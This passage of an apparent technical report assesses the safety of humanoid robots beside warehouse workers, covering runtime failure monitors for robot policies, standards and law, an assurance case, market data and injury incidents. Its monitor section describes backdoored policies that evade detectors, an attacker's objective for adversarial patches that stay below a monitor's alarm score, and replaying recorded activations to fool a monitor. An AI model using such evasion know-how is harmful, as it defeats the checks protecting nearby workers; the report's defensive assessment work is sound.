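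The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. If every alarm makes the humanoid stop in mid-step and 3% of those stops end in a fall, 29 false alarms per shift cause nearly one fall on average. If an alarm from the VLA's monitor only makes the robot finish its step and hold the bin for 20 seconds, the same 29 alarms delay work by about ten minutes. The designers could also require several alarms in a row before the robot responds. This helps less than it would if the checks were independent, because neighbouring checks use nearly the same data and a false alarm often repeats. Each extra check also delays the response by a tenth of a second.

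Suppliers can set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of past successful runs. It guarantees that the false alarm rate on new successful runs will not exceed a chosen limit, provided that they resemble the past ones. With 20 past runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold has to be the highest of the 20 scores. One run with an unusually high score therefore raises the threshold permanently, and Seligmann and colleagues found that such outliers made some detectors miss many failures. The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. Their test runs included unfamiliar layouts, and on the drawer task with π0.5, VLA-FAIL gave a false alarm in about a third of successful runs despite the 5% limit.

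### Accidental failures and deliberate ones

Sentinel and VLA-FAIL were tested on accidental failures, such as those caused by moved or resized objects. An attacker can produce different symptoms. *TMT* points out that a backdoor can work through actions that each look plausible, such as opening the gripper. It adapted five anomaly and failure detectors to search for backdoors, and they had trouble telling a triggered run from a normal run of an unfamiliar task.

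Some deliberately caused failures look enough like accidental ones to trigger a monitor. A frozen robot falls behind schedule, so a progress probe should detect it after a few seconds. Plan comparison probably would not, because a robot that keeps planning to stand still has consistent plans. Seligmann and colleagues list confident stopping among the failures that VLA-FAIL can miss. A backdoor that sends the arm smoothly to the wrong place would also be hard to detect by comparing plans, since Sentinel's plan comparison caught only 44% of smooth failures.

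*ActFovea* (2026) may work better against attacks. It checks whether the images, their timing, the robot's own movement and its planned actions are all consistent with the same physical event. A replayed image or a false joint reading should make them inconsistent. *ActFovea* also addresses the gap between one plan and the next, which the SilentDrift attack uses to build up small, smooth errors.

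An attacker who knows the monitor can optimise against it. In the notation of the formula for adversarial patches, the attacker solves

maximise over p: E[ d( π(x ⊕ T(p)), a ) ] − β · E[ s(x ⊕ T(p)) ]

where s is the monitor's alarm score and β sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The comparison of camera and joint sensors by Jiahao Wang and colleagues held up against such patches. The team also made patches that had to preserve the visual features of the robot's arm, and the more strictly they enforced this condition, the closer the damage came to that of random noise.

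That result depends on what the detector measures. Those patches work largely by disturbing the model's representation of the arm, so hiding the disturbance weakens the attack. A progress probe lacks this protection because it reduces about 2,000 activations to one weighted sum, and an attacker can in principle change the activations in any way that leaves the sum unchanged. The assessor should ask whether anyone has attacked the monitor with full knowledge of how it works.

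### When the monitor shares the policy's sensor or computer

If the policy errs in 1% of passes and a separate monitor misses a tenth of those errors, errors get through in 0.1% of passes. If glare blinds a camera that both rely on, the monitor can miss nearly all of the policy's errors.

| Monitor | What it reads | What could mislead it together with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan comparison | The policy's own plans | Anything that causes smooth but wrong plans |
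| Activation detector or progress probe | Numbers inside the policy | An image that leads to a wrong action but normal activations |
| Video model | The robot's camera images | Glare, a blocked view, an adversarial patch or a misleading sign |
| Distance filter with its own LiDAR | Distances from a separate sensor | Little that affects only the camera, but glass or interference can mislead the LiDAR |

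The hardware that runs the monitor also matters. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that runs the backup controller and the switching logic on a separate chip to protect against malware that has infected the complex controller.

Monitors that read activations are difficult to separate in this way because their data comes from inside the policy's computer. Moving the monitor to another chip protects its code, but an attacker in the policy's computer could still send it activations recorded during a normal run. A distance filter with its own LiDAR, processor and connection to the motors avoids this problem, although it has less information about what the policy is doing. On the humanoid, even this filter needs the balance controller to apply its limits.

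A monitor can also delay the policy when both run on the same computer. Seligmann and colleagues measured only 1 to 3 milliseconds of extra delay for VLA-FAIL on a powerful graphics processor, but the monitors they compared it with sample 32 plans at a time and were too slow to run live. The assessor should measure the policy's delay on the robot's own computer with the monitor running.

### Why these monitors do not earn a performance level

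How often a monitor fails dangerously depends on how often the robot needs it and how often it misses. If the humanoid makes 60 passes an hour and one dangerous movement in every 20,000 passes, it needs its monitor once every 333 hours. If the monitor catches 64% of dangerous movements, the same share of failures that Progress Probes caught in simulation, it misses one about every 930 hours. PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

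For twenty robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, this monitor would cut the number of unchecked dangerous movements from 240 a year to about 86, if every alarm came in time. The improvement is worthwhile, but people cannot rely on the monitor to protect them.

To reach the limit for PL d, the monitor could miss no more than one dangerous movement in 3,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would require it to catch about 9,000 dangerous movements without a miss, but Sentinel's real-world test included ten robot failures. The failures tested would also have to be representative of those in the warehouse.

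Conformal prediction does not fill this gap because these monitors use it to limit false alarms, not missed failures. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that Sentinel is not formally guaranteed to detect failures, and that such a guarantee would require data from failed runs. Seligmann and colleagues write that robots working around people cannot rely solely on VLA-FAIL. Ordinary graphics processors also lack the hardware failure data that a performance level requires.

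The warehouse can still use such a monitor to make the robot pause more often than its safety functions require. The supplier can first run it for a month without letting it control anything. Twenty shifts give 9,600 passes, enough to measure the false-alarm rate under real lighting and with real bins. Recordings of the alarms can also guide repairs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a method that traces failures in operation to the training demonstrations that influenced them.

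Testers learn little about missed failures from a silent month, because dangerous movements are rare. They have to stage failures at the bench with dummies, including frozen plans, smooth movements to the wrong place and a hand that opens too early. They should time each failure from the start of the dangerous movement until the robot stands still, and compare that with how long the arm takes to reach the dummy.

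## Meeting the standards and the law

A company that puts the humanoid beside its warehouse workers has to satisfy the law as well as its own assessor. Laws set duties for makers and owners, and technical standards describe ways to meet those duties. Following a standard is voluntary, but Carole Franklin, who leads standards work at the US automation trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

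The rules depend on where the robot works and who can walk up to it. The table compares the rules for the example humanoid when it works in its warehouse, restocks shelves in a shop open to the public, or tidies a home.

| Rule | Warehouse | Open shop | Home | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | For the arms and the cell, not for falls | No | No | Risk assessment, stop and force tests, security assessment |
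| ISO 25785-1, balancing industrial robots | Planned for about 2028 | No | No | None yet |
| ISO 13482, service robots | No | Yes | Yes | Tests of contact with people |
| ISO 13849-1, safety functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Performance level of each function |
| IEC 62443, industrial security | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Assessment of the maker's development process and of the parts |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes | Yes | Probably | Declaration of conformity, risk assessment, instructions |
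| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Length of security support, contact for reporting flaws |

### What the existing standards cover

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the industrial robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the cell around it, so the maker and the installer must each show that they meet their own part. The standard suits arms on a fixed base or a platform, so it helps with the humanoid's arm speed, light curtain and restart button but not with the risk of the robot falling over.

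The 2025 edition includes security requirements, and in February 2026 the testing company SGS assessed a series of collaborative arms from the Chinese maker Dobot against them. It checked threat modelling, access control, communications, protection of settings, ports and interfaces, and software updates. These areas cover most of the routes that researchers have used to get into Unitree's robots. SGS's announcement gives no test results, and SGS staff helped Dobot refine the design during the assessment. A buyer should ask for the assessment report and check which firmware version the testers had and what they tried.

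IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers how manufacturers develop products, Part 4-2 covers components, and Part 3-3 covers whole systems. The series' security levels run from 1, for protection against accidental misuse, to 4, for protection against specialised attackers with large resources. These levels are based on the type of threat, whereas performance levels under ISO 13849-1 are based on the rate of failure. The humanoid's stop needs both a security level and a performance level, and a high rating on one does not make up for a low rating on the other.

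ISO 13849-1 grades individual safety functions, not whole robots. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm, which works without a fence at up to 10 metres a second, has 47 safety functions at performance level d. The humanoid's supplier could buy a light curtain with the same grade, but that grade would not cover the robot's balancing software.

ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for robots in shops and homes. Its new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will replace the 2014 edition, and the final draft was in the approval phase in June 2026. The new edition sets requirements according to the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. Prather lists dynamic stability and untrained users among the risks that existing standards miss. Both matter more in a shop than in a factory, because a child may run up and hug the robot.

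### The unfinished standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the largest gap, the safety of robots with actively controlled stability. In June 2026 it was a committee draft open for consultation, and there was no sign of a later stage by early December. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that the project was approved in May 2025 and has a 36-month schedule, so publication would be due around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Franklin also said that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, so the group defined its subject as robots that may fall when power fails.

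The draft applies only to industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access. For homes and public places, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482. A humanoid that restocks a shop at night behind locked doors would probably be in scope, but not once customers come in. Visitors walk through the example warehouse, so its owner should control their access to the robot's area and record how.

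The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person. If an operator steers the humanoid by remote control for its first month, the standard may not cover that month. It also does not cover hazards from freezers or from dangerous loads such as acids.

Part 1 covers the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating such robots into applications, and questions such as how close the workers' bench may stand to the robot would belong there. Publishing Part 1 in 2028 would therefore not settle those questions for the warehouse.

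Robots on stable wheeled bases have more standards and drafts to work from. ISO 3691-4 already covers driverless trucks, and ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, a working draft, covers other mobile machines but excludes those that balance. ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*, a committee draft, covers the data used to train humanoids, including its quality and security, and could give buyers a common format for provenance records.

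### European law from January 2027

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. The German testing company TÜV NORD notes in its *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that there is no transition period. A warehouse that buys identical humanoid robots before and after that date could therefore have some covered by the old law and others by the new one.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) exempts machines made for temporary research use in laboratories and machines made for the military or police. A company that puts a research robot to work in a warehouse cannot count on the research exemption. Some household appliances are also exempt, and lawyers may disagree about whether a humanoid robot for the home qualifies.

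Several general requirements are hard for a balancing robot to meet:

- **After a stop, any drift from the stopping position must be harmless.** A humanoid that switches its joints to damping sinks to the floor, so the maker has to show that this cannot hurt anyone.
- **Protective devices must stop the moving parts if one of their components fails.** For the humanoid, a broken light curtain must therefore lead to a balanced stop, not a loss of power.
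- **The instructions must state when the machine is stable, including during foreseeable breakdowns.** Losing power is a foreseeable breakdown, so the buyer should look for the maker's answer on this point.

The regulation also affects who counts as the manufacturer. If an installer joins the robot, light curtain and safety controller into one working cell, the cell can itself count as a machine, and someone has to take responsibility for it as the manufacturer. An owner can also take on the manufacturer's duties by making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that adds or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Loading a contractor's new policy into the humanoid could qualify.

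A maker can prove compliance more easily by following a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has officially listed. Authorities then presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 on 7 September 2026, but only under the old directive. That listing expires on 20 January 2027, so a buyer should check which standards the EU has listed under the new regulation.

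### Security and AI in the European rules

Under section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. An open motor channel that lets a hijacked laptop topple the humanoid would break this rule. The machine must also collect evidence of interference with its software. An attacker with root access could delete that evidence, so the warehouse should copy the logs to another computer.

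A supporting standard, EN 50742, was in its final vote in early October 2026. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes three steps for the maker. The maker first lists the software, data and connections on which a safety function depends. It then estimates how easily an attacker could corrupt them, given the machine's exposure, the attacker's ability and the time available. Finally, it chooses a security level from 0 to 3 based on this estimate and the possible injury. For the humanoid's radio stop, the level would probably be high, because visitors come within radio range and a fall can cause serious injury. Makers who already follow IEC 62443 can use that standard instead.

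The standard fits a balancing robot poorly in one respect. IBF Solutions explains that a machine has to enter a safe state when it detects corrupted safety data. An attacker could therefore corrupt messages to force a stop, which can make a humanoid fall. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft's catalogue entry, also notes that the standard does not cover the safety of control systems, so a maker could meet it in full without showing that the balance controller works.

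Machinery makers wanted more time to meet the Machinery Regulation's security rules. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), which several trade associations signed, asked for the rules to start on 11 December 2027, together with those of the Cyber Resilience Act. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 without granting this delay.

Under that amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Machinery had been subject to both those rules and machinery law. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should in principle need one conformity assessment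 instead of two, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

It is unclear how many of the humanoid's models the new requirements will cover. The amended definition of a safety component includes AI meant to reduce risks to people and AI whose failure endangers them. According to an explanatory passage, AI meant only for automation does not perform a safety function. A supplier could cite this passage to argue that the VLA is only automation, even though the VLA could swing a bin into a worker. That argument is much weaker for the policy that keeps the 70 kg robot upright, because the robot could fall on someone if the policy failed.

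The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products in general. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents. The duty to report a flaw applies when a criminal uses it in a European warehouse, but not when a researcher uses it to take over his own robot, as Laflamme did.

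The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation*. From then on, makers must ship products without known exploitable flaws, keep a list of each product's software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A warehouse that expects to use a humanoid robot for ten years should ask for a longer update period in the contract.

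### The US restriction on foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security. Constantin (2026), in *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*, explains that the term means mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds, and that listed equipment cannot get the authorisation almost every electronic device needs for the US market. The rule applies whatever the maker's nationality, but Constantin argues that its target is China.

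Companies may still sell, import and use robots with an earlier authorisation, according to DLA Piper's *FCC adds foreign-made power inverters and advanced robotic devices to Covered List* (2026). Jacobs, in *The US just banned Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters*, adds that these robots can receive updates until 1 January 2029.

The government body behind the decision argued that hostile actors could use the robots' network connections to watch Americans or take control of the robots remotely. These concerns are credible because the G1 regularly sends reports to servers in China and has flaws in its Bluetooth set-up. The risk from software updates is harder to address by testing, because the maker can replace a robot's software after a laboratory has examined it, and a government with power over the maker could order it to do so.

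The charge of protectionism arises because the FCC sorts robots by where they are made, without testing how secure they are. A foreign maker can apply to the Department of War for an exemption, but Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026) notes that this requires extensive disclosures about its investors, suppliers and manufacturing. Jacobs expects that applicants will also have to show plans to move production to the US. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the US to "stop smearing Chinese companies". The government's decision describes dependence on foreign suppliers as a risk in itself, so support for American production is part of its declared purpose.

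The list does little to protect a particular warehouse. Robots already in use keep the update channel that causes concern. The rule may also block better hardware. For example, fixing the G1's weak radio link depends on new hardware, which would normally need a new authorisation. A robot built in the US can be sold however poor its security is. The Vision 60 shows that an American company's robot can have serious flaws, so an American buyer still has to check every connection.

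### China's standards and export licences

China has moved quickly to plan standards for humanoid robots. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes a six-part framework from February 2026, with one part on safety and ethics. In August the industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). These would include methods for grading what a humanoid can do and a system of unique identifiers.

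Binding rules are further off. On 2 December 2026 the ministry published plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on ethics and others on electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and data. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) ("China introduces mandatory ethical standards for humanoid robots") reports that the consultation runs until 9 December and covers only whether to begin drafting. Each project then has 18 months, so the standards are unlikely to be ready before mid-2028. Unitree, UBTECH and AgiBot are among the main drafters of the ethics standard. They know the machines well but have a reason to favour requirements that their products already meet.

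The ethics standard would limit emotional companionship and bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), a robot would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is on, and users could switch off its emotional mode with one touch. These rules matter in homes but hardly at all in warehouses. Another rule would require owners or recyclers to erase all data irreversibly when they scrap a robot. This would stop attackers from finding passwords in scrapped humanoids, but it might not protect data in resold ones.

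From 29 December 2026, exporters in China also need a licence to ship certain legged robots and specified joints, software and technology. The commerce ministry cites military uses such as reconnaissance. A warehouse abroad should ask whether replacement parts and firmware updates for its humanoid robot need a licence, because a customs delay could hold up a security fix.

### An assurance case for the humanoid

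A company that buys the humanoid in early 2027 would use it for more than a year before ISO's balancing standard, the EU's new AI requirements for machinery or China's mandatory standards are likely to take effect. Until then, certificates can cover only parts of the robot and its cell. A certificate shows that a named product met named requirements when tested, but those requirements may not cover every hazard beside the workers' bench.

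An assurance case addresses that question with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assessor starts with one overall claim, divides it into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one, and writes down the assumptions. Someone outside the project then looks for gaps. The humanoid could have a certified light curtain, a security assessment and a CE mark, which is the maker's statement that it meets EU law, and still fall when the curtain stops it. The assurance case has to include that fall, even though none of these covers it.

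Suppose the overall claim is that the humanoid can work beside the two workers without a fence and have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for PL d.

| Smaller claim | Evidence available now | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requests reach the robot in time | Certified sensors, a watchdog and measured delays | Yes, as far as the robot's own computer |
| The robot stops without falling | Twelve clean stops by Ding and colleagues, and higher failure rates in other tests | No |
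| Nobody can take over the robot remotely | Security tests, current firmware and a separate network | Only for known flaws |
| The policy does not strike or trap a worker | Runs with dummies, force tests and a separate LiDAR | Only to the limit that the number of runs allows |
| The policy contains no backdoor | Provenance records, signatures and trigger searches | No |
| Runtime monitors catch the remaining errors | Small studies of failed tasks | No |
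| Staff keep the protections in place | Lockout records and observation of several shifts | Yes, with regular checks |

The claim about stopping falls short most clearly. Twelve successes in twelve trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 22%. A robot that stops ten times in an eight-hour shift, or 1.25 times an hour, must fall less than once in 1.25 million stops to meet the target. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3.75 million stops without a fall. Failure rates of 3% or more in other tests suggest that current robots would not pass.

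Runs without incident cannot settle the claim about backdoors, and published research is less useful for security than for accidents. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity and standards.

The whole argument is less certain than any single claim in it, because every claim has to hold. If an assessor were 95% sure of each of the seven claims, and the doubts were independent, the assessor would be about 70% sure (0.95^7) that all seven hold.

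The assessor can make the safety case easier to support by limiting what it claims. If the humanoid is behind a strong fence, the case depends on the fence, the gate and the lockout procedure rather than on the robot's balance, control policy or passwords. Load calculations, inspections and records can support all three. The case still has to cover the technician who goes inside the fence.

Each assurance case also needs a list of events that reopen it, such as a new policy, a firmware update, a moved bench or a newly published flaw. Installing a firmware update immediately may change how the robot balances, but delaying it leaves a known flaw unfixed. The warehouse can install the update first on one humanoid kept behind a fence, repeat the stop and balance tests on it, and set a deadline of a few days for updating the rest.

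## Comparing deployment with the assurance behind it

Companies are buying humanoid robots in growing numbers, although nobody can yet complete an assurance case for one that works beside people without a fence. The danger depends on how many robots are in use, what they do and who is near them.

### How many humanoids there are and what they do

Makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Chinese factories alone made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and an official at China's industry ministry expects more than 100,000 for the full year, according to Global Times. Market researchers counted far fewer shipments worldwide in the same six months. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000, as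 Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.

China therefore made at least 15,000 more humanoids than all makers worldwide shipped. Some may be in storage or in the makers' own training centres, and the ministry may count machines that the researchers leave out. Reports on the same IDC data also disagree about China's share. Koetsier's headline gives 95%, while TechNode's is *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026), perhaps because one counts robots by maker and the other by destination. A buyer should treat production figures in a sales presentation as evidence of factory capacity only.

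Counterpoint's third-quarter figures are more useful because they link makers to customers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 published them in *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) ("Global humanoid robot shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter").

| Maker | Share of more than 16,000 robots | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 28.8% | Reception and visitor guides, with some factory loading and assembly |
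| Unitree | 26.1% | Research, education, software development and entertainment |
| UBTECH | 19.8% | Reception, tours and exhibitions, plus a separate series for car and electronics plants |
| Booster Robotics | 5.3% | Software development, education and robot competitions |
| Galbot | 5.0% | Shops and pharmacies |

Most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places. AgiBot's fleet at the Chimelong theme parks should reach about 1,000 by the end of the year, and Galbot's pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has moved from a trial to daily operation. Deployments in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. UBTECH is more optimistic and has raised its 2026 shipment forecast for its factory series to 5,000.

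These market categories do not closely match the danger to people. A research robot usually works near a few people who know what it can do, whereas a robot hired to dance at a shopping centre performs in front of children. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) ("Five-year-old girl loses four teeth to a kick, operator responds") cites an estimate that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. An amusement park manager told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that beginners can easily learn to use the remote control.

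The shipment counts do not show how many factory humanoids work behind a fence. Even the G1 that Ding and colleagues tested worked behind a light curtain. A publicity photograph of a humanoid in a car plant may leave out the barrier, so a buyer has to visit the site to check.

### What the public incidents establish

At least four people were hit by humanoids between November 2025 and June 2026, and an engineer had a narrow escape in September.

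| Incident | Harm | Who or what controlled the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Science museum in Xiangyang, 12 November 2025 | Five-year-old girl lost four teeth and needed three stitches | A contractor's operator |
| Test of a Unitree G1 in China, reported December 2025 | Engineer in pain after a kick | The robot copied a person's movements |
| Shopping centre in Chengdu, February 2026 | Elderly person knocked over and bruised | The robot left a preset path; the operator's role is unclear |
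| Amusement park in Urumqi, 1 June 2026 | Boy kicked in the abdomen, not seriously hurt | The park's manager, according to the boy's parent |
| Test in Shaoxing, 7 September 2026 | None | An engineer started a programmed routine |

The term "remotely operated" can be misleading. The operator of a robot like the G1 may only choose a routine or a walking direction, and so may be unable to stop a kick that has already begun.

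A robot in a clown wig was performing martial arts in Urumqi when its spinning kick hit a boy of about six. *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026) ("Robot's martial arts show in Xinjiang goes wrong") reports that the show had no barrier and that the robot kept moving forward as it punched and kicked. According to HK01, the parent told reporters that the manager was operating the robot and that staff did not react. The park hung up on a newspaper that called for comment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot only as a likely G1 and treats the cause as unknown. The operator may have chosen the kick at the wrong moment, or the routine may have carried the robot closer to the children than anyone expected. A barrier set farther back than the robot could kick, with an allowance for its drift, would have protected the boy in either case.

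Accounts of the Shaoxing test also conflict on other points. adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026) reports that the engineer started the robot's program and that within seconds it turned and kicked towards him. The kick hit the remote control in his hand, and he dodged another. Headlines about a robot attacking an engineer therefore overstate what happened, and La Voce di Venezia's *A Shaoxing un robot radiocomandato sfiora un ingegnere* confirms that he was unhurt.

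Nobody has established who made the Shaoxing robot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes it to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while HuffPost Greece attributes it to Unitree. The cause is also uncertain. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. But the robot finished with a martial-arts bow, which suggests that the routine may have run as programmed while the engineer stood in its path.

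The cause is clearest in Xiangyang, because the museum admitted that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake at the controls. The operator was still in training, and the girl's family asked for his training records but did not get them, according to China Newsweek. The robot was rehearsing for a show that had not officially opened. Yangcheng Evening News reports that the museum's contractor has since settled with the family, and that the museum still puts on robot shows. The contractor confirmed that the robot was a Unitree, but when a reporter asked whether anyone had modified the robot's software, the contractor said only that it provided operating services.

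News of the injury spread nine months after it happened, so other injuries may remain unknown. Viral videos can also lead people to believe in accidents that never happened. According to Sina News, an Indonesian marketing team admitted in August 2026 that it had staged a clip of a Unitree robot hitting people, which had circulated as an accident in China.

Failures that hurt nobody can still expose a missing check. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that a robot tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026 and kept kicking on the ground while the performers backed away. NDTV attributes this to confusion caused by the crowd but gives no evidence. Whatever the cause, the robot's software should have ended the routine once the tilt sensor showed that it was down. A test with a Unitree H1 went better. The robot lashed out while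 hanging from a frame, and engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone, according to heise's *Humanoid robot lashes out during tests*.

None of these reports mentions an attacker or anyone examining the robot's logs. A forged command could produce the same kick as an operator's mistake, so investigators would need the logs to tell the two apart.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, one of the best-funded American robot makers, raises the question of whether companies act on safety warnings from their own staff. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in a federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. He claims that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

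Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull. The claim is based on impact tests of the Figure 02 robot, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil). His complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. He had prepared a safety plan for two prospective investors, and he alleges that the company "gutted" it in the month the funding round closed. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025).

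Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Gruendel says the company gave a "change in business direction" as its reason at the time. If he can document this, the discrepancy will matter to a jury, but it would not prove that the robots are dangerous.

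No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the allegations remain unproven. The case is largely about why Figure fired an employee. Buyers do not need to wait for a ruling to learn how hard the robot hits, because anyone with a robot and a force sensor can measure it. That measurement matters more as sales grow, and Figure forecasts more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029.

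### What makers publish

Makers disclose different things, and no single company's disclosures are a complete example for the others. The lack of a public document is weak evidence against a maker, because the maker may share safety files only with customers.

| Subject | A useful public example | What a humanoid buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety functions | Mantis Robotics: 47 functions at PL d, with an outside certifier | A grade for the whole stop, including balance |
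| Security testing | Dobot: an assessment by SGS against ISO 10218:2025 | The results and the firmware version tested |
| Vulnerability handling | Universal Robots: affected versions, fix and temporary protections in one notice | The same for every flaw in the humanoid |
| Injuries | Mostly news reports and bystanders' videos | Injuries and falls, with hours of operation |

Unitree's disclosure is uneven. It has a programme for reporting security flaws, but owners still struggle to find out which firmware fixes which flaw. In October 2026 its new H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a company event. The day before, Unitree had published a video of the robot kicking in a car door and lifting the front of a vehicle. The company did not answer questions about the fall, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

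The fall damaged only the robot, but buyers cannot calculate a failure rate if a company publishes only its successes. Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) describes a wide gap between such demonstrations and proof that a robot can do a task repeatedly. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, adds that people draw misleading conclusions from a dancing humanoid that they would not draw from a dancing robot arm.

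The MR-1, an arm that Mantis sells for work without a fence, is the strongest evidence that AI robots can earn safety certificates. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) reports that the Finnish subsidiary of SGS certified it. The arm reaches 90 cm, carries 5 kg and moves at up to 10 metres a second. At that speed, the load alone would carry 250 joules, about half the energy of the falling humanoid, and the arm could cross its whole reach in about a tenth of a second. It is therefore safe beside people only if its built-in distance sensing detects them early enough for it to slow down.

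The MR-1 shows that an independent body can certify a fast arm to work without a fence. The certificate covers the arm but not the buyer's installation, and it does not transfer to humanoids, which can fall when they lose power. The announcement gives no stopping times.

### Has the market outrun the assurance?

The argument that deployment has outpaced assurance rests on more than the number of robots. Public venues already use humanoids in front of crowds, while the first standard for robots that balance to stay upright is probably more than a year away. About half of the known robot flaws have a confirmed fix, and researchers have repeatedly gained full control of robots from Unitree, the second-largest seller. *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a monthly review from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, describes gaps in the law that humanoids exposed throughout May.

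On the other hand, factories and warehouses are mostly still running trials, and few injuries are known among tens of thousands of robots. Most happened during martial-arts kicks or tests, not while robots were carrying bins, and simple precautions would have prevented several. The park manager who spoke to China Newsweek assigns four trained operators, has an operator and a safety guard at every show, and clears the crowd before large movements. He also forbids fast, sweeping movements while the robot interacts with children.

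Counting injuries cannot settle the disagreement, because nobody publishes how long the robots spend near people. If 40,000 humanoids had each spent 100 hours near people, the four known injuries would amount to one per million hours, which is at the limit for PL d. If each had spent 1,000 hours, the rate would be one per 10 million hours, well below the limit. The robots could therefore look too dangerous or quite safe depending on a number that makers could collect but buyers do not have. The comparison is rough in any case, because some injuries came from operators' mistakes, many dangerous failures hurt nobody, and some injuries never reach the news.

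The argument for low risk is convincing where a fence and trained staff are in place. It is weak for shopping centres and parks, which account for most of the growth, because the same manager says precautions there depend on each operator's conscience. It is also weak for the example humanoid, which would work beside two people without a fence. A low injury rate among robots on a stage or in a laboratory provides almost no evidence about that job. Factories expect to expand their use in 2027, so more people could be working beside such robots without a fence before the balancing standard is ready.

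### Questions to ask before buying the example humanoid

A buyer should put these questions to the supplier in writing and make the answers part of the contract.

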